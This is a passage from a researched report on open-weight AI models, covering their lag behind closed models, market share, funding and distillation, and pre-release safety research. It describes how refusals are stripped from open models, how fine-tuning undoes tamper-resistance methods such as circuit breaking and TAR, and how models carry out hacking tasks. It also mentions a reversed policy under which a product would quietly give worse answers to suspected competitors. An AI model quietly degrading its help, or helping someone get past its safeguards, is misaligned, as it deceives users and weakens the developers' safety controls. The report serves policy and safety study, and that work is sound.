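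AISI compares release dates, so it measures the lag on the day the open model comes out, when the lag is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and Epoch's average includes that waiting time. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a hobby project by yaroslavvb (2026), also compares release dates. It uses a commercial index of general ability and finds that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older. So GLM-5.2 alone was about three, four or seven months behind, depending on the test.

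AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind on its aggregate measure of capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI found it five months behind on short cyber tasks. Both estimates could be right, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

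More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag towards the longer end. In October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. On a small test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, open models were about seven months behind.

| Who measured | What they tested | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
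| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The same index | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | Aggregate capability | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
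| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Bengio and colleagues say only that the lag is less than one year, which is consistent with every figure in the table.

These figures describe the best open model, regardless of the hardware it needs. People who want to run a model on their own computer have to wait longer. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

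### What a lag does to the length of a task

A lag in months is easier to picture as a difference in the length of task a model can complete. Suppose again that this length, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. A model L months behind can then complete tasks 2^(−L/4) times as long as the leader can. If the best closed model can complete 16-hour tasks, an open model four months behind can complete 8-hour tasks, one seven months behind can complete tasks of just under 5 hours, and one twelve months behind can complete 2-hour tasks, which is the one-eighth ratio that came up in the argument over *AI 2027*.

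This calculation assumes that the doubling time is steady, that open models follow the same curve at a constant distance, and that people run both kinds of model with equally good software and equal budgets. It also assumes that a lag measured on one kind of test holds for long tasks, which looks doubtful because GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long network attack than on short tasks. AISI could not tell whether models stalled there because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they could not sustain a long plan.

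The calculation also does not measure reliability, which matters more for some work than for other work. A company needs a model that gets its accounts right nearly every time, but someone who can keep trying after a failure may not. If a model completes an attack in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Attempts with open models are also cheap. At the developers' list prices, AISI estimates that a full-length run on its simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About seventy DeepSeek runs therefore cost as much as one Claude run, but they are of little use if they all stall at the same step, and on a real network each failure might alert the defenders.

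### Kimi K3 and Muse Spark

In July 2026, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a strong and very large open model. CAISI (2026) had published a joint assessment of it with AISI a few days earlier. In an attack on a simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it six and seven times.

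The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a flaw to taking control of the machine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

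CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so these results compare the models' capabilities. The public versions of the American models have safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone with bad intentions, K3 may therefore have been closer to the closed models than the scores suggest.

Later open models could also do harm despite being months behind. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because a published fix strongly hints at where the flaw is, but it leaves ordinary users very little time to get the update.

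K3 and GLM-5.3 are also good enough for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes both as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. It also claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1. That is surely an exaggeration, but open models have become more useful for such work since then.

Meta had made its name in open models with Llama, but Epoch lists the version of Muse Spark that Meta launched in April 2026 as available only through Meta's service. It scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, within a point of two closed models that were two months older. If Meta had published the weights that day, the best open model would have been roughly two months behind by the strict rule, compared with an average of six. Instead, Kimi K2.6 arrived twelve days later with 151.6. The capability lag thus depends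 partly on what a few companies choose to release, and a single release can change it immediately. Each month that Meta waited to publish Muse Spark's weights would add a month to that model's lag.

### A third of the work and 4% of the money

Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, reported in 2026 that open models do roughly a third of real-world AI work but earn only 4% of the revenue. The two figures cover different periods. Open models processed nearly a third of the tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025, as Shrivastava (2026) explains in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The 4% comes from May to September of that year, when they processed only about a fifth. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report but uses figures from the same period, 20% of use and 4% of revenue.

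The 4% figure almost certainly comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), the OpenRouter study in which closed models cost about six times as much as open ones. At that price ratio, open models with a third of the tokens would bring in about 8% of the revenue.

Later data from Vercel, which hosts websites and software, fit that estimate well. Vercel runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many models. According to its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), open-weight models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026, 29% in June and 36% in July. Their share of spending stayed under 4% through June, then rose to 8.6% in July. These shares imply that other models cost at least ten times as much per token in June and about six times as much in July.

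Customers had started to pay for better open models; prices had not fallen. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and Vercel credits Moonshot and Z.ai with more than 90% of the growth in open models' share of spending. This weakens the idea that open models can only win the cheap end of the market, but it is only one month's data, and Anthropic still received 65% of spending with 30% of the tokens.

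Vercel's definition of open-weight covers only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four companies that serve their own models. It leaves out models such as Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the true open share on the gateway is probably higher. Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, whatever the customer paid.

A more basic flaw in measuring use by tokens is that a million-token coding job counts as much as a thousand short chats of a thousand tokens each. In June 2026 the five models with the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, Shrivastava reports, but American companies with closed models still led by number of requests. Google had 28.7% of requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had about another 20%. Open models get a disproportionate share of the jobs that use many tokens, such as coding and agent work.

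Much of the world's AI use never passes through a gateway. Nagle and Yue leave out subscription chatbots such as ChatGPT, which makes the open share look bigger than it is. They also leave out fine-tuned models and private use, which makes it look smaller. Nobody has a good count of private use, so the open share of all AI use is unknown.

Surveys can capture some of this hidden use. In May 2026, SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of those who used open models ran them in a live product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. About 40% of all the developers therefore had an open model in a live product or service, and about 45% had a closed one. This gap is much smaller than the revenue figures suggest, although the survey counts a developer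 who uses a model once a week the same as one whose product depends on it.

### Downloads and the move to Chinese suppliers

Hugging Face's published download counts are the easiest way to see whose open models people choose. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre, Kaffee and colleagues, uses them to track each country's share. In the most recent year of its data, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%, the first time China had led the US. The category "International/Online" was larger than either, at 23.8%. Two companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which develops the Qwen models), together had 14% of all downloads, more than four-fifths of the Chinese share.

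*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models since November 2023. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025, and by March 2026 they were more than 400 million ahead. This total changes slowly because it includes downloads of models that people have since abandoned, so Chinese models must have had a large lead in recent downloads to overtake American ones.

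Token counts show the same shift. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. According to ARY News' summary, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, Chinese open models had 1.2% of the traffic in late 2024, peaked at nearly 30% in 2025, and averaged 13% over that year. The headline is wrong to call this global usage, since the data come from one platform. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* now puts Chinese companies above half of OpenRouter's usage, up from about 2% in mid-2025. That 2% is hard to reconcile with the 13% average, so the speed of the rise is less certain than its direction.

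Downloads are a poor measure of how much people use a model. A company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated test may download the same model every night without anyone using it. Download counts also favor small models, because more people have hardware that can run them, and they exclude everyone who uses an open model through a hosting company.

Longpre and colleagues also found that models whose developers disclose their training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in an earlier period to 39% in the most recent year. Open models have become more popular while outsiders have become less able to see what went into them, which matters for safety.

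### Where open models lead today

Open models clearly have one of the four kinds of dominance, as the base on which other people build. This conclusion rests mostly on the fact that anyone can modify them, and the survey of developers is consistent with it. Closed models clearly lead in revenue, with more than 90% of it on both gateways. They also lead in capability on every test here, by margins that range from slight on some general benchmarks to very large in making working attacks.

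It is harder to tell whether open or closed models are used more. On OpenRouter, open models lead by tokens but not by requests. On Vercel's gateway, they were still behind in July. If we could also count all conversations with ChatGPT and other subscription chatbots, closed models would very probably be well ahead, at least among observable uses.

Of the six futures, these measurements best fit an open majority behind a closed frontier, although open models so far hold a majority only on some platforms and by some counts. An open frontier looks further off, since the lag has lasted through more than three years of measurement. The lag could shrink quickly if one of the leading companies published its best model. It could also grow quickly, because a handful of Chinese companies now supply most of the strongest open models. If they kept their next models closed, the lag would grow by a month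 every month until somebody else caught up.

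## Who would pay for open models, and who would gain

The companies that supply the strongest open models pay to train them, and then anybody with enough hardware can sell access to them. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on training, and people run 10^15 tokens through the model before a better one replaces it. That many tokens is about ten times all the OpenRouter traffic in Aubakirova and Midha's study. Training then costs an average of 50 cents per million tokens. If running the model costs another 25 cents, the developer has to charge 75 cents to break even, while a rival host that downloaded the weights for free can charge 25.

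The developer can match that price and never recover the $500 million, or it can charge more and lose customers. If it keeps a fifth of the traffic, its training cost comes to $2.50 per million tokens served. The $500 million is realistic, since *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) cites an estimate of about that much for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and costs have been rising.

Actual prices follow this pattern. In September 2025, Nagle and Yue counted 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. That summer a million tokens cost $0.23 on average from an open model and much more from a closed one. Competition between hosts is probably the main reason for the gap, but prices alone don't show whether open models were also cheaper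 to run. Among open models, those with more hosts were only slightly cheaper.

A developer can reduce the problem, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 by delaying the release of the weights and requiring large hosts to negotiate terms. Both measures bring in money by making the model a little less open.

### Reasons to publish anyway

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain and lose by opening their models. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the short-term costs, so they conclude that developers must expect long-term benefits. Estimates of this kind assume that companies judge their own interests correctly. If a developer opened its model by mistake, this method would wrongly infer that it expected large long-term benefits.

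One long-term plan for funding open models is to make money by selling something else. People use models more when they are cheap, which benefits companies that sell chips or rent out computers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, points out that the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not need any particular model to stay ahead, because they profit from offering as many good ones as possible. All three host Chinese open models. But they profit from closed models too. Amazon has put $8 billion into Anthropic, according to Grogan, and Anthropic spends heavily on Amazon's chips and cloud services. Cloud companies therefore have good reason to host open models, but much less reason to pay for an open frontier model.

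A company that earns its money from ads in its apps can also give away a model, since outsiders' improvements may make its own products better or cheaper to build. Meta was the obvious candidate, and it released the Llama models for several years. Tan and colleagues note later press reports that Llama 4 would be the last of the family and that Meta was shifting its focus to closed models.

Challengers have a different reason to release open models. A company with the fifth-best closed model will struggle to sell it, but people may try the fifth-best model if it is free and they can adapt it. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reported that Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, made its debut in July 2026 with an open-weight model built for customisation. Competition can also push a company to open its models.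 The head of Baidu, the Chinese search company, had argued for closed models, but according to The Decoder, competition from successful open ones led Baidu to release Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

Challengers that publish open models may be tempted to stop once they catch up. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) implies this through a theoretical model in which the developer of a general AI model bargains over revenue with a specialist who adapts it. When the AI model is weak, the developer partly opens it, because the specialist would not pay full price for a closed version and can improve an open one. When the AI model is strong, the developer often closes it. This fits Google's practice of publishing smaller models and keeping its best ones closed.

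Governments can also pay for open models. A government that holds a copy of the weights can keep using the model if the supplier changes its terms, and a country whose models become the world's default gains influence over what others build. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* attributes China's strength in open models partly to subsidies and other government support.

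The institute wants the United States to use protection from antitrust law as an incentive for releasing open models. American laboratories are asking Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate on security. Under the proposal, a laboratory that claimed it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk tests. The models would need to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the laboratories' main business. The institute admits that few models would meet all of these conditions.

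### The case for public AI

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can be excluded. Published weights fit this description fairly well, but Tan and colleagues call open models "impure" public goods because people need scarce hardware and electricity to use them. They compare the situation to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that readers have to hire a private guide to find anything.

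They conclude that public money should pay for running and fine-tuning models and for collecting data, as well as for training. They want institutions such as universities, national laboratories and public utilities to do this work and answer to the public for it. They also worry about feedback. A company with a closed model can learn from its users' conversations where the model fails, but conversations with an open model are scattered among many hosts that rarely share them, so its developer learns much less.

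Several public projects already support open models. Researchers trained BLOOM, an early open language model, on a French public supercomputer, and the volunteer group EleutherAI trained models on a supercomputer at an American national laboratory. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers experiment on the inner workings of large open models without owning the hardware. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility uses donated computing power from several countries to offer free access to public models.

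The best results came from LAION, a non-profit that trained models on public supercomputers in Germany and Italy. Tan and colleagues say its models, which link text to images or sounds, matched or beat similar closed models at release. CLAP, its model for sound, had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026.

Public language models have done less well. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million hours of computing time on specialised chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is worth about $20 million, or 4% of the training budget in the example above. Tan and colleagues, who support the project, call the models it has produced so far "unremarkable" compared with the leading open families.

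They also cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope to answer the objection that governments run technology projects badly. Those projects succeeded, but no company was releasing a better alternative to GPS every few months. A public model will be out of date soon after release, so either it has to remain useful anyway or the public has to keep paying for new ones.

### How Apertus and OLMo have fared

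Switzerland's Apertus is a good test of whether a public model can be useful without being the best. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre developed it and published the weights, the code and the training data. The first version came out in September 2025, and some users called it unusable. Within a year, it had more than four million downloads, at least 70 known deployments outside the project and over a hundred derivatives, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better and can interpret images, but Apertus is still weak on some important tasks.

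The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of administrative documents to Apertus. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and is restricted in where it can send them. DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the Basel news site Bajour runs the model in its own newsroom to draft a newsletter and search the cantonal parliament's debates for politicians who have contradicted themselves. These users care more about privacy and Swiss languages than about having the most capable model. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, says the team never meant it to rival ChatGPT.

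OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and is as open as Apertus. In late January 2026, the smaller version of OLMo 3 had 170,000 downloads a month, while a Llama model of about the same size had 6 million. The comparison is a little unfair to OLMo 3, which had been out for about two months, while the Llama model had been out for a year and a half. Pythia, a much older non-profit model, had 900,000.

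Apertus's four million downloads in a year come to about 330,000 a month, which puts it in the same range as these two. Private money still matters to such projects. The telecoms company Swisscom is a partner of the Swiss AI Initiative, which develops Apertus, and the chipmaker Nvidia has joined the US National Science Foundation in supporting the Allen Institute's models for science.

### Copying the leaders

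Closed companies also unintentionally subsidise open models when other developers distil the closed ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains that distillation is attractive because the follower can learn from examples what the leader had to discover, such as how to make a model reason or use tools well.

The examples a follower trains on cost little. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, and the CNAS paper cites an estimate that their exchanges with Claude totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the price of GPT-5's output in November 2025, that much text would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. The follower still has to train a good base model and pay for its own computing, but it avoids a great deal of trial and error.

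Nobody knows how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation. To find out, researchers would have to train the same large model twice, with and without the distilled answers, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on science and coding than on abstract puzzles. Their developers may have copied those skills from other models, or may simply have concentrated on work that customers pay for. CNAS argues that such competitive companies would hardly bother with distillation if it did not work. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that it helps only to a limited extent and does not fully explain how good the Chinese models are.

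The effect on the leader could be severe. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) presents a simple economic model in which a competitor buys tokens from the leading company and uses them to train a cheaper model. More tokens make the copy better, with diminishing returns, but it never quite equals the original. Users who care most about quality stay with the leader, a middle group chooses the copy, and the rest buy neither.

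In one of their illustrations, 1,000 users value the leader's model at anything from nothing to $100 a month, spread evenly, and each values the copy half as much. The leader charges $60. Without the copy, it has 400 customers and takes in $24,000 a month. If the copy then appears at $15, the leader keeps only the 100 customers who value its model most and takes in $6,000, plus whatever the competitor paid for its tokens. The copy gets 600 customers, half of whom were buying nothing before. Users as a whole are better off, because the value they get exceeds what they pay by $12,500 a month, up from $8,000 before the copy appeared.

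The leader can respond with a cheaper model. If the new model matches the copy in quality and price, and customers prefer the bigger company when offers are equal, the leader takes all 600 of the competitor's customers. Its revenue recovers to $15,000, less the cost of launching the second model. Sen and colleagues think this response is better for users than punishing distillation, because prices stay low. They show that a large enough fine would stop distillation if someone can reliably detect it, but the leader could then charge what it liked.

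Their economic model leaves out the next generation of AI. It assumes the leader's original AI model already exists, and nobody decides whether to train a better one. Someone worried about investment would say this decision is the one that matters. If the leader expects to recover only a quarter of its usual revenue, it may not spend the $500 million, and then there would be nothing new to copy. CNAS (2026) made this complaint in September, arguing that Chinese open models undermine the bet that today's spending on AI will earn enough to fund the next breakthrough.

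This is less serious the longer a lead lasts. If open models catch up after four months and every customer leaves that day, a closed developer must earn $125 million a month above its running costs to recover $500 million. With an eight-month lead, it needs to earn only half as much a month. In reality, many customers stay longer, so the developer keeps earning after its lead ends.

Distillation also discourages the leading laboratories from releasing open models, because competitors can use a strong open model to train their own. The Manhattan Institute says the top American laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear copying. Sequoia points out that a Western laboratory could lawfully use Moonshot's Kimi to help train its own model, Inkling, whereas the terms of GPT and Claude forbid this.

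### The savings that users leave behind

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers would have saved by switching from closed models to open ones. They checked each closed model on OpenRouter, week by week from June to August 2025, and calculated the savings whenever an open model scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at less than a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

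They repeated this with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the replacement. Customers would have saved between 57% and 80% of total spending on OpenRouter, with a median of about 71%. To estimate worldwide savings, Nagle and Yue started from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies, which had put spending on this kind of AI service at $8.6 billion in the first half of 2025. They projected $35.1 billion for the full year and applied the median saving to get their headline figure of $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market's size, combined with the range of savings rates, give savings from $20 billion to $48 billion.

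The weakest step is assuming that a model with a higher score and a lower price is better for the customer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some of these replacements would have disappointed people. Nagle and Yue list other sensible reasons to stay with a closed model, such as avoiding the work of rewriting prompts that suit it or wanting an established company to hold liable. Some customers are mistaken. The researchers met organisations that believed a foreign model could send their data abroad even when they ran it on their own computers.

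Not all the savings depend on openness, either. Nagle and Yue also estimated that users of open models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more if those models had not existed, partly because many of them had cheap closed substitutes. Some people on an expensive closed model could therefore have saved money by moving to a newer closed one.

In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) say that switching would have saved consumers $25 billion, without mentioning these limits. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. The estimate is also getting old. By June 2026, open models handled 69% of the OpenRouter tokens that the investor Tomasz Tunguz could classify, so many OpenRouter customers have already switched.

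Most of the $24.8 billion would come out of the closed companies' revenue. Users would save that amount, but the companies would have less to spend on training. That may not bother people who want open models to match the frontier without distillation, but anyone who expects open models to keep following the closed ones should hope that customers don't all switch at once.

### Does openness spread power?

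Supporters hope for more than cheaper AI. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, is more concerned that a few private companies can now determine who works at the frontier and what research they may do there. He gives the example of an Anthropic policy under which its product could quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

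He takes the danger of AI-assisted weapons seriously and does not think openness should override every other concern. But he thinks that safety comes from finding mistakes, as it did in aviation and medicine, and that more people will find more of them. He proposes a research commons, an open institution with frontier-scale computing, the best researchers, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He accepts that it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes that having fewer resources would push its researchers towards ideas that richer laboratories overlook.

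Open weights do spread some kinds of power. When 16 companies offer the same model, no single company can cut off a customer's access to it, and a customer with enough hardware can run the model itself. Much of the software for running models is also free, including vLLM, an open-source program that many hosts rely on.

The ability to make new models has spread much less. Nagle and Yue found that every heavily used model in their data, open or closed, came from a company. Konwinski himself puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Even to run a large open model, customers often rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a customer who switches from Claude to DeepSeek may still pay the same cloud company.

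Tools can also concentrate power again. Tan and colleagues give the example of volunteers who write open-source software with a coding agent such as Claude Code. A subscription is by far the cheapest way to use the best models, but it usually requires the company's own program, which records the volunteers' instructions, corrections and code. Volunteers can use an open program instead, but they pay several times as much. Those who subscribe give a closed company valuable records of how good programmers work.

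Konwinski's favourite precedent is the internet, which grew because its designers let anyone build on its basic rules. But a frontier model is far more expensive than writing software that follows those rules, and it is out of date within a year, while the rules last for decades. The internet's openness also did not stop a few companies from dominating search and social media. Open weights protect people from a supplier that treats them badly, because they can leave. They also need computing power if they want a say in the next model, which is why Konwinski asks for so much money.

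### Which money leads to which future

| Who pays | What they get | What could stop them | Which future it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers of chips, cloud services or advertising | More demand for their main product | A closed model that serves them better | Open majority behind a closed frontier; an open frontier if one of them publishes its best model |
| Challengers and their investors | Users and a reputation | Catching up, or running out of money | Open majority behind a closed frontier, and perhaps later an open period that ends |
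| States seeking influence or independence | A say in what the world builds on | A change of policy, or fear of misuse | Open frontier, if they pay for models that match the best |
| Public institutions | Models that they can inspect and keep | Small budgets and the cost of constant renewal | Publicly provided open AI |
| Grant-makers and a research commons | Research and shared tools | Too little computing power | Defensive decentralised development, if they put protection first |
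| Closed companies, through distillation | The price of the tokens | Better detection, or less investment at the frontier | Open majority behind a closed frontier; unmanaged spread where anyone can copy cheaply |

Securing open-source software takes far less money than training a frontier model. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which Ramaswamy and Perault present as an example to follow, has given €24.6 million to more than 60 open-source projects, or about €400,000 each. That can keep an important piece of software secure, which is what defensive decentralised development needs, but it would not cover training a large model. For frontier models to be open, someone has to spend billions on a model and then let competitors sell it. A large company or a state might do this for a while, but either could stop before the next model.

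## Experiments on the safety of released models

The developer of an open model cannot monitor or fix the copies that other people run, so it has to do its safety work before release. It can choose what the model learns, try to make the weights hard to modify, test how dangerous others could make the model, and withhold it if the results are alarming.

Most developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can remove these refusals cheaply once they have the weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face already holds thousands of versions of open models with the refusals removed, including hundreds of OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Beyond the Binary*, a longer report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for something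 else, and standard tests often missed the change.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Nobody can extract knowledge from a model that never learned it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this idea goes by training several language models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, a program searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. The strict filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This recheck used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

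The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. They first had to fix the test, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers. On the fixed test, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. In other subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

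Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. That is still a small amount of text, about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anybody who can fine-tune a model a little can usually do more. They expect good text to be harder to get than computing power. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making the text and test questions used here, and the text was a substitute for more dangerous information. Nobody knows how much of that dangerous information an attacker would need.

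A bigger weakness of the filter is that filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave them one. A model with a search tool could therefore look up some of what it never learned. A person who can find the right passage can also read it, which makes this weakness less serious, but the filter still gives little protection for information that is easy to find online.

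### Training the weights to resist change

An older approach leaves the dangerous text in the training data and tries to make the knowledge unusable. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing is scrambled when a dangerous subject comes up. O'Brien and colleagues found that it worked about as well as filtering against ordinary questions about those subjects, and that it also stopped models from using dangerous passages people gave them. But it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the models, even on harmless encyclopaedia articles. Most people who adapt an open model have innocent reasons, so they could remove the safeguard without meaning to.

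TAR, a method that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model to resist fine-tuning. During training, the developer simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the weights to make those attempts fail. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it is computationally demanding and delicate to run. They cite two later studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. In their review of methods that work after the main training, attackers could consistently undo the protection within several hundred rounds of adjustment, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models withstood 10,000 rounds. Protection added after the main training is probably easier to undo because it mostly teaches a model not to use what it knows, which a little more training can reverse.

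Filtering and circuit breaking together worked better against several attacks than either did alone, but no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the missing information. Teaching filtered models false biology did not help either. The models sometimes scored higher on the dangerous questions afterwards, perhaps because the false documents still made them more familiar with the subject.

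Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss these techniques, and they want companies that publish open models to invest more in them. On current evidence, more of that money should go into choosing the training data than into protecting the weights afterwards.

### Filtering out a skill

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related data from the model's training, including the environments in which the model learns by trial and error, but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody had verified the figures independently. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

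The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than the model before it. Moonshot had slowed the growth of a dangerous ability, which fits its stated aim of not publishing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" in hacking. The comparison covers only the model as Moonshot trained it, so it does not measure how much of the lost ability someone could restore by fine-tuning.

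O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology is easier to filter because filtering works on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and fails on general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking seems to fall between the two. It requires facts about particular programs, but much of it is ordinary skill at reading and writing code, and removing that skill would eliminate most of a model's commercial value.

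Filtering a model also protects people only from misuse of that model. A criminal can choose among all open models, so a single unfiltered model of similar ability is enough to undo the protection from every other developer's filtering.

### How dangerous could somebody make gpt-oss?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of it that a capable attacker could produce. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with good technical knowledge, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed almost all of the model's refusals without reducing its capabilities. They then trained one version on biology, with web access, and another on hacking exercises.

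OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions behind the decision to release the model. The first was whether an attacker could bring it up to "High" capability, OpenAI's internal term for a level at which, for example, a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology.

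OpenAI answered no to both. The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. On outside tests by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The hacking version hardly improved, and it could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

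Wallace and colleagues also checked whether reducing the biology in the training data had made a difference. OpenAI had roughly halved several biological data sets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. O'Brien and colleagues had removed nearly everything on their chosen subject, whereas a model that reads half as many documents about a fact may still learn it, so the two results are compatible.

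The comparison with other open models makes gpt-oss look worse than it was. OpenAI gave its own model special training but tested the competitors as they were, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The tests could also make gpt-oss look safer than it was, because a real attacker might have better data or better software around the model than OpenAI's testers did.

Özcan and colleagues object mainly to the standard. They call it a moving target because whether a model is "substantially" more dangerous than others depends on what other developers have already released. OpenAI also applied the standard under its own rules, without outside oversight. SecureBio supplied some of the measurements, but OpenAI made the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability with no comparable tests.

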